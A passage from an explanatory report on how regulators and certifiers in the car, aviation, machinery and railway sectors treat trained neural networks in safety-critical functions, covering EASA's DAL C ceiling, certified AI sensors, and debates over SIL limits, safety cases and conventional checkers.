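An audit of this kind can establish that the centre has, for example, a procedure for checking whether its training data suit the task, but not that a particular network detects people. The certificate is still useful to a future assessor, who can concentrate on whether the developers followed the procedures and what the tests found. TÜV Rheinland also offers product certification, so a later certificate could cover a component. It says evidence prepared under ISO/PAS 8800 may be relevant to type approval, the official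 permission to sell a car model, but that is a separate decision.

Suppliers of computers and operating systems for automated cars often advertise ASIL D, and buyers can easily mistake such a claim for one about the network. What the claim is worth depends on its subject:

| Subject of the ASIL D claim | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Development process | The company's procedures are strict enough for ASIL D | Whether a given product followed them and works |
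| Processor | Chip faults are rare enough, or the chip detects them | Whether a correctly calculated answer is right |
| Operating system | Programs get the memory and computing time they need without disturbing each other | Whether the network detects people |
| Trained network | The network meets its own safety requirements, including limits on its mistakes | Whether the sensors and brakes meet theirs |

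The claim depends on the trained component only in the last row. The exida certificate for Red Hat's vehicle operating system, which the AutomatedTrain handbook mentions, belongs in the third row, at ASIL B instead of ASIL D. Dongfeng's certificate belongs in the first row.

### Aircraft: a ceiling at DAL C

In the 2024 second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said that it will at first accept a machine-learning constituent in airborne equipment only if nothing inside it needs DAL A or DAL B. A constituent is the trained model and the data processing it needs, which developers treat as a single unit. EASA says it set this limit because it has little experience with its own guidance and because nobody yet has an accepted way to demonstrate compliance with some of the hardest objectives. It intends to revisit the limit as it gains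 experience.

DAL C is for failures that would significantly reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload, but would not normally kill anyone. For large aeroplanes, such failures may occur up to about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, compared with 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is the upper limit of SIL 1, and is a thousand times the upper limit of SIL 4. The comparison between DALs and SILs is loose, because a DAL sets how rigorously engineers must develop an item, while the rate applies to the failure condition as a whole.

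EASA also does not let developers use redundancy inside a machine-learning constituent to get around the limit. Aircraft designers can normally give redundant items a lower level than the function they perform together, much as car engineers do in ASIL decomposition, but a developer cannot build a machine-learning constituent that needs DAL B from two networks at DAL C.

A paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026) describes a second EASA scale, which can be confused with the DAL. It has AI levels from 0 to 3, which rank how much authority people hand over to the AI. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 3 it can act with little or no human intervention. These levels are largely independent of the DAL, so a Level 1 system that only gives advice can still be safety-critical if a pilot has no time to check the advice before acting on it.

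### What learning assurance asks for

EASA calls its replacement for the usual software evidence "learning assurance". The main steps are:

1. Specify what the constituent must do, the conditions it must handle (its ODD) and the quality of data it needs.
2. Collect and label data that cover those conditions, and divide them into independent sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
3. Justify the type of model and the training method, and state in advance how well the model should perform on unseen data.
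4. Test the trained model against its requirements, including its stability across the whole ODD and its robustness in adverse conditions.
5. Convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft, and test again in case the conversion changed its behaviour.
6. Decide whether the remaining uncertainty calls for an extra layer of protection.

The assurance level determines how much of this is compulsory. For the most critical items, someone independent has to confirm that the developer has met an objective, while for less critical ones EASA lets the developer decide whether to meet some objectives.

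The promise in step 3 takes the form of a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may perform in service than in the test. A simple version applies if the n test images are independent and come from the same conditions as those in service. With confidence 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √[ln(1/δ) ÷ (2n)]

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the added term is 1.2 percentage points, so if the network misreads 1% of the test images, the developer can claim an error rate of at most 2.2%. Reducing the added term to 10⁻⁵ would take 15 billion images, although 300,000 would be enough to support a claimed error rate of 10⁻⁵ if the network misread none of them. Bounds like these can support a function in which the crew or another system catches occasional mistakes, but they offer little help at DAL A.

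### The unfinished industry standard

EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and the American engineering body SAE have worked since 2019 on a joint standard meant to give developers a recognised way to do all this. It is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to their slides on the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety assessment calls for anything above DAL C.

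The draft and EASA's initial position agree on airborne equipment but not on air traffic systems, which have scales of their own (SWAL and AL, with 1 as the strictest level):

| Highest level open to machine learning | EASA, 2024 | ED-324 / ARP6983, draft of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne equipment | DAL C | DAL C |
| Air traffic systems, SWAL scale | SWAL 3 | SWAL 2 |
| Air traffic systems, AL scale | AL 4 | AL 3 |

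A supplier of air traffic software could therefore comply with the finished standard and still exceed EASA's limit, unless EASA relaxes it.

The slides also cover whether a network's mistakes are random or systematic. Engineers are to treat the sensors and processors as hardware with random failures, and the deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. But SAE International and EUROCAE also describe their approach as performance-based, with thresholds and accepted errors. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means within the permitted error rate. A network that misreads one runway sign in 200 would then be correct software if its requirement allowed one in 100, and the designers of the surrounding system would have to make those misreadings harmless.

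The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, which ended in April 2025, and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked use cases and other supporting documents are due in June 2027. Until ED-324 is published, developers have no finished industry standard even for the levels EASA is willing to consider.

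### Aviation rules and approvals so far

EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal will connect these rules to the existing ones for each part of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirms that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out learning during operation. Developers can still retrain a model offline and introduce the retrained version as a controlled change.

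In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, and took comments until 12 August. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), this draft would let an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set minimum. The idea has some merit, since an assessment that counts only the harm from failures ignores the accidents a system prevents. It could also allow machine learning in some functions that now need DAL B, if the limit for machine learning stayed at DAL C and the other restrictions allowed it, but the evidence about the network itself would be no stronger.

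EASA plans to write special conditions for the first applications. These are extra requirements for features that the existing rules do not cover. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has one for machine learning, because the specifications for small aeroplanes do not cover it adequately. A special condition sets out what an applicant must demonstrate, but it is not an approval.

The September 2026 conference paper lists EASA's guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved airborne network. According to the paper, industry is exploring AI to assist pilots. The American report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) also finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. These documents don't rule out an approval somewhere for a less critical function, but they contain no precedent for DAL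 A or DAL B.

British military aviation sets no fixed limit on how critical an AI component can be. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) asks designers to make the AI less critical as far as practicable, for instance by adding conventionally developed safety monitors that limit what the whole system can do. Each applicant then agrees an approach with the authority. The authority recommends models that stay fixed after training, and warns that testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible and no substitute for rigorous development. This gives designers more freedom than EASA's limit, but leads to much the same design as the checkers proposed for trains.

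### Machinery: who must assess, and to what level

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Makers of most machinery can declare their own products compliant, but the manufacturer of a safety component whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The same applies to a self-evolving safety system built into a machine.

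It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a frozen network. The term suggests a component that keeps changing after delivery, but a frozen network's behaviour also comes from machine learning. A cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body either way. The regulation determines who must assess the component and does not set a maximum SIL.

TÜV Rheinland explains that two standards set the safety levels for machinery. EN 62061 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to machines and covers only SIL 1 to SIL 3, while EN ISO 13849 uses Performance Levels from PL a to PL e. Machine builders therefore cannot certify to SIL 4 under either standard, whether or not the machine uses AI.

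Machinery standards also give little guidance on AI. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on machine learning in machines, includes examples such as a packaging robot that works out how to stack items of different sizes. It excludes safety systems that use AI, such as sensors that protect people. Fraunhofer IKS finds that the machinery standards mainly require AI to meet the same requirements as conventional software, without explaining which models, error-reducing methods or measurements would meet them.

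### A camera with a SIL 1 certificate

The manufacturer Invanta has nevertheless obtained a certificate for NeuraSafe, a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people near presses, crushers and robots. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces that the sensor has been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. When someone enters a danger zone, the sensor can stop the machine, prevent it from starting or warn the operator. Invanta calls it the world's first certified camera sensor of its kind.

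Of these products, this one comes closest to being a trained component with a SIL claim, but Invanta's announcement names neither the certification body nor the scope of the certificate. An assessor may have accepted evidence that the AI misses people rarely enough for SIL 1, or the certificate may be based on the camera's hardware, self-tests and conventional software, with separate conditions for how well it must detect people.

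The two possibilities differ greatly in how much they would prove. If a worker enters the danger zone once an hour, the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour allows the sensor to miss at most one entry in 100,000. A SIL 4 detector on a train that meets a person once in 1,000 hours has the same limit per encounter, so Invanta would need the same 300,000 representative encounters without a miss. A hundred machines running continuously could record that many in about four months.

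If the certificate does include the AI's misses at that rate, the result is impressive, but it would not transfer to a railway. A camera in a factory hall watches a fixed area a few metres away, often in steady light, whereas a detection system on a train at 120 km/h has to detect a person more than 800 metres ahead. Invanta also mentions requests for outdoor installations but gives no error rates for them.

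Invanta is working towards higher SILs. At those levels, an assessor who interprets the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 broadly would apply the standard's "not recommended" (NR) mark to the sensor's AI.

### A sensor with a SIL 2 certificate and no AI claim

The certificate for ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, is much more detailed. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (29 June 2026) rates the sensor SC 2 and PL d and describes it as "SIL 2 Capable". The certified function is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone and bring the machine to a safe state. The certificate does not mention machine learning.

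The certificate gives failure rates in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure in 10⁹ hours. Safe failures account for 394 FIT, detected dangerous failures for 2,801 and undetected dangerous failures for 150. The safe failure fraction is therefore

(394 + 2,801) ÷ (394 + 2,801 + 150) = 95.5%

which limits a single complex device to SIL 2. The PFH is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, also in the SIL 2 band, and equals the 150 FIT of undetected dangerous failures. It thus covers only hardware faults and makes no allowance for an echo that the software misinterprets.

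A sensor with a trained network could have the same PFH on its certificate, calculated the same way, no matter how often the network missed people. A buyer of an AI sensor should therefore ask whether the figure includes misclassifications and, if not, where the assessor dealt with them.

ADAR also has an easier task than a camera that recognises people. It reacts to anything large enough, so its developers can specify the function by size and position without defining what a person looks like. The evidence for its programming is also conventional. According to Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, the developers wrote the software in Rust, a language designed to prevent certain kinds of memory error.

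All About Industries reports that ADAR's makers intend it to work as a safety layer beneath a robot's cameras and AI, independently checking that the surrounding space is safe. The AI that chooses the robot's path then doesn't need a SIL for protecting people, provided the sensor can stop the robot in time whatever the AI commands. exida still requires the machine builder to calculate the PFH of the complete safety function, including the parts that stop the robot.

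| Sector | Product or process | What was certified | Level | Does the trained part carry the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Dongfeng's development and research centre | Management processes under ISO/PAS 8800 | No ASIL given | No |
| Cars | Red Hat's vehicle operating system | Operating system | ASIL B | No |
| Aircraft | No airborne network in EASA's 2026 overview | Nothing yet | Initial ceiling of DAL C | No claim to carry |
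| Machinery | Invanta NeuraSafe | Camera sensor, exact scope not published in the announcement | SIL 1 | Possibly |
| Machinery | Sonair ADAR | Ultrasonic sensor, hardware and software | SC 2, SIL 2 capable, PL d | No, the certificate mentions no trained part |

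## The case for keeping AI to the lower levels, and the replies

European aviation keeps trained networks out of its two strictest assurance levels, and the railway software standard marks them "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards. Supporters of such limits cite the available evidence, the severity of potential accidents and the ease of enforcing a fixed rule. Some critics doubt that SILs are a good measure of safety at all.

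### Claims should not exceed the evidence

The most common argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer may claim a SIL only if the evidence supports it.
2. The evidence obtainable for a trained network supports SIL 1 at most.
3. Therefore, functions above SIL 1 should not use trained networks.

CENELEC's working group and EASA defend their limits with a version of this argument. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, also states in *Artificial intelligence and functional safety* (2022) that the methods for verifying AI do not yet provide the same assurance as traditional techniques. Lauthier (2026), in *Certifying AI in Safety-Critical Systems*, a talk on automated railways, calls AI "exceptionally difficult to certify" to SIL 3 or SIL 4 without extensive additional controls.

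The conclusion does not follow, because the second premise is about a component and a SIL belongs to a function. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make this reply in most detail. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) argues that strong assurance for the whole system should rest on weak assumptions about the AI in it. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) advises developers to treat a trained component as an untrusted black box and to guard it with something external. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI", and think that attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy usually provide little credible assurance.

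The reply works for a network that drives a train under ETCS, because ETCS supplies the SIL 4 evidence for speed and distance. It is weaker for detecting people. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may need AI too, in which case the developer has to find evidence for a second network.

### Accidents that kill many people

Erskine and Milburn observe that an autonomous train has to handle fewer variables than an autonomous car, but that its accidents could be more catastrophic. Their observation can support a permanent limit, though they do not favour one. The argument would be that a trained network may have a dangerous failure mode that nobody has discovered, and that such a failure could do the most harm in a SIL 4 function, which protects many people at once. Networks should therefore not be used in these functions.

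Severity alone cannot justify this conclusion, because the SIL already reflects it. The argument depends on doubt about the failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a network misses one lorry in 10,000 on level crossings, but sees a 5% chance that a hidden flaw makes it miss one in ten. The average probability of a miss is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0051

or about one in 200. The possible flaw accounts for 98% of this figure, so improving the network's performance on familiar lorries would make almost no difference. If a collision could kill 50 people instead of one, the same doubt would cost 50 times as many expected deaths.

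The reply is that when no conventional equipment can do the job, people also die if a railway does without the neural network. Suppose that in fog a driver notices 60 out of 100 people on the track in time to stop. A detector that catches half of the other 40 would save 20 lives, even though a 50% miss rate is far too high for any SIL.

This is a good reason to install the detector alongside the driver, but not to certify it to a high SIL or remove the driver. If the detector alone also detects half of all people, a driverless train would stop for 50 of the 100, fewer than the driver would stop for alone.

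The reply also applies only to hazards that conventional equipment cannot cover. Erskine and Milburn mention six American rail accidents that killed nine people and that investigators attributed to drivers' sleep apnoea. They say that automatic train protection already reduces the main risks of human error in driving, so such accidents are a better argument for installing train protection than for trusting a network.

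Extra protection can also cause harm. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, gives the example of a fire protection system that releases its extinguishing agent into a room full of people when there is no fire. A detector that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and triggers hard braking could injure standing passengers, so the railway has to analyse that hazard even if it claims no SIL for the detector.

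### A rule that is easy to enforce

A third argument is that commercial pressure makes a fixed limit safer than case-by-case approval. Companies gain from automation, and case-by-case approval depends on expert judgement, which deadlines and money can influence. An assessor can apply a fixed limit without judging how good a network is. EASA's ceiling has this advantage, although EASA gives other reasons for it.

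Railways are under real pressure to automate, and Lauthier calls automation "a competitive imperative" for them. Erskine and Milburn report that trains on Rio Tinto's ore line used to stop three times on a typical journey to change drivers, which added more than an hour. In 2019 the French railway SNCF hoped to run fully autonomous trains by 2025, and Deutsche Bahn hoped to run driverless ones by 2023.

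The main objection is that a fixed limit encourages developers to relabel functions. Braband and Schäbe expect an assistance system to need "normally no SIL if a human can always override the system". A developer who cannot certify an obstacle detector could put an attendant in the cab and call the detector an assistant. The detector would then no longer fall under the limit, even though the camera, network and brakes would be the same.

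Sometimes the new label is correct, because the attendant does watch the track. An assessor can test this by asking whether the risk would still be acceptable if the detector never gave a warning. If it would not be, safety depends on the detector, however it is labelled.

Careful analysts can resist relabelling, as Foreste and colleagues did when they asked for design changes instead of granting every function the low level its designers wanted. A fixed limit still requires expert judgement, but experts apply it to the risk analysis instead of the neural network, and railway engineers have more experience with risk analysis.

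### Whether the levels are a good measure

Redmill, a safety consultant, accepted SILs as targets but objected to how people used them. He wrote that the processes prescribed for each level were value judgements, and that even careful work does not necessarily achieve the level. He cited a warning about the common fallacy of concluding that a system has a required SIL because its developers followed the process for that SIL. Following the process shows only that they have produced the kind of evidence the standard requires.

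He also points out that a SIL does not indicate which properties matter in a particular use. In one case a momentary power loss crashed an air traffic control system, and controllers had no radar for the hour or so it took to restart. A low failure rate would not have made up for the slow recovery.

McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, looked for evidence that the risk from software falls as the level rises. He found that the evidence "does not support the assumptions" that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates (quoted in Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010, *Software safety*), though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive. An article in the SCSC Newsletter, a British publication for safety engineers, likewise finds "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to a failure rate, and says that any link can at best hold on average.

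These criticisms show that nobody has demonstrated how well the processes work, not that they fail. Decades of railway experience might settle the question. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, added up published figures for four types of interlocking and for ETCS equipment on trains, which came to 7.1 × 10⁸ hours of operation. He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of SIL 4 signalling.

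Most unsafe failures do not cause an accident, because usually no other train is in the way. Short therefore estimated the number of unsafe failures by comparing them with trains that pass closed signals. In Britain, about one in 500 of the potentially serious cases led to an accident, so he cautiously assumed that one accident had happened and that 500 unsafe failures lay behind it. He then guessed how many hours the result would cover if he could include axle counters, trackside control units and other interlockings.

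| Equipment counted | Hours | Unsafe failures per hour, one accident assumed | The same at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures only | 7.1 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1) |
| With Short's guesses for other equipment | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ (SIL 3) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ (SIL 3) |

The last column uses the factor of 3.0 that applies to a failure-free record. All the rates are upper limits, so the true rates may be much lower. Short rounds his more optimistic result to 10⁻⁸, the edge of the SIL 4 band. But about 97% of the hours used to calculate it come from guesses about axle counters and control units, so the record is consistent with SIL 4 but does not confirm it.

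Critics cannot argue against neural networks by claiming that conventional software comes from a process known to achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because nobody knows that. But finding that the evidence for conventional software is weaker than people thought does not show that a network is good.

The evidence for conventional signalling software also goes beyond its development process. Engineers can check the code against written requirements and sometimes prove that it meets them, and its service record contains no known accident. Even if conventional SIL 4 software failed 100 times as often as the target allows, its failure rate would be 10⁻⁶ per hour. A detector that encounters one obstacle every 1,000 hours and misses one in 100 would fail ten times as often.

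The criticism should still make developers more careful about checkers. If a safety argument depends entirely on a SIL 4 checker, the label is not enough to show that the checker works. A complete proof of a checker with a few dozen lines of code is better evidence than a large checker's compliance with the prescribed process.

### Safety cases instead of levels

Habli and colleagues describe an "inductive gap" between a good process and a low failure rate, and they want developers to close it with an explicit argument about the product. Redmill made a similar proposal for components. A supplier would state how rigorously a component was developed, who assessed it, how it did in tests and how it has performed in use, instead of calling it "SIL 2". A supplier could make all four statements about a trained network.

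Safety cases became common in Britain after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, according to *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026). Offshore operators then had to show that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. Railway suppliers also write safety cases, but they use the techniques that CENELEC prescribes as well. The alternative is to drop the prescribed techniques and judge the safety case on its evidence.

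The University of York published a method of this kind for machine learning in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, each with a template for the argument:

1. Take the safety requirements of the whole system and determine what the trained component must contribute.
2. Turn this contribution into requirements that developers can test, such as the share of people it may miss at a given distance.
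3. Justify the training and test data.
4. Justify the choice of model and how it was trained.
5. Verify the model with data that its developers did not use.
6. Show that it still works once installed in the system.

AMLAS covers the machine-learning component and relies on a separate argument for the system around it. UL 4600, which Haxthausen and colleagues applied to their train design, covers the whole autonomous product and leaves the developer to choose the methods and the acceptable failure rates.

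Braband and Schäbe criticised the 2019 draft of UL 4600 for explaining what to argue but not how. According to the draft's preface, conformance is "not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle". The same criticism applies to AMLAS at SIL 4. A developer can fill in every template and still not have the hundreds of thousands of representative encounters that the second stage would require. McDermid, who favours evidence about the product, warned that neither approach can readily show that the risk from software is as low as reasonably practicable.

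Bloomfield and Rushby support safety cases but want stricter ones. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires arguments without gaps and a record of "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. If a developer claims that a network detects people at 300 metres, a defeater might be that nobody in the test images was lying down. The developer must then refute the defeater or change the claim. This helps prevent developers from merely collecting favourable results, but it only covers the defeaters that someone thinks of.

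British nuclear engineers combine both kinds of evidence. As Stroud describes it, one "leg" of their argument covers how well the supplier developed the product, and the other consists of independent checks, such as statistical testing. The engineers must not count the same technique in both legs. For an obstacle detector, the first leg would have large gaps, so the second would have to be unusually strong, which it could not be if the independent testers used images from the developer's collection.

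Erskine and Milburn report that the Australian rail safety regulator accepted the safety case for Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains, although the project had not solved every problem of watching an open track. The central assumption was that people would rarely get in the way, because the line runs through remote country. That assumption would be false for regional trains in Germany, so an operator there could not reuse the argument.

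### Four forms of limit at a closed signal

A regulator can limit AI by banning it above SIL 1, by making developers justify its use, by allowing it only to advise people, or by requiring a checker. One function that shows how these limits differ is stopping a train before a closed signal, on a line that does not transmit its signals to the train. A driver reads the signals today, and a camera with a trained network might replace the driver. Suppose the risk analysis requires SIL 4 and the train meets one closed signal an hour.

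| Limit | What stops the train | Can it run without a driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban above SIL 1 | The driver or conventional train protection | Only if the railway installs equipment that transmits the signals |
| Burden of justification | The network, if the developer can justify it | In principle |
| Advisory use only | The driver, with the network's warnings | No |
| Use only under a checker | The checker, unless it accepts a "proceed" | Yes, if the checker rules out a false "proceed" |

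A ban would force the railway to keep its drivers or buy equipment such as ETCS. This would cost money but not reduce safety, because a proven alternative exists. No such alternative exists for detecting people, so the same ban could lead to deaths if it also prevented the neural network from assisting a driver.

CENELEC's NR mark in effect puts the burden of justification on the developer. The SIL 4 limit would allow the network to mistake one closed signal in 100 million for "proceed", and the developer would also have to show a systematic capability of SC 4. No developer has evidence close to this, so for now the mark has the same effect as a ban. But developers could use better evidence to meet the rule without a new edition of the standard. The rule's weakness is that the assessor must know enough to reject a persuasive but inadequate justification.

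Advisory use can improve safety immediately. Suppose the driver overlooks one closed signal in 10,000 and the network one in 100. If their errors are independent, both overlook only one in a million. But a driver who gets used to the warnings may pay less attention. If the driver then overlooks one in 50 of the signals for which no warning comes, both overlook one closed signal in 5,000, twice the driver's original error rate. Erskine and Milburn expect a period of AI support for drivers before any move to autonomous trains. A railway would have to measure the drivers' attention during that period as well as the network's errors.

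A requirement for a checker is closest to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, which is that governments encourage or require external monitoring, separation and fail-safe design in high-risk uses. In this example, the checker would have a map of all the signals and would stop the train at each one unless it accepted a "proceed". The network would find the signal in the camera image, and the checker would confirm by conventional means that the right lamp was lit and that the signal belonged to the train's own track. If the network overlooked a signal, the result would be an unnecessary stop instead of a collision.

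The remaining danger is a false "proceed", for example when low sun makes an unlit green lamp look lit. The checker supports SIL 4 only if its developers can show that such errors are rare enough. They could make the check much easier by having each lamp flash a code too fast for people to notice, but the railway would then have to modify every signal, which the camera was meant to avoid.
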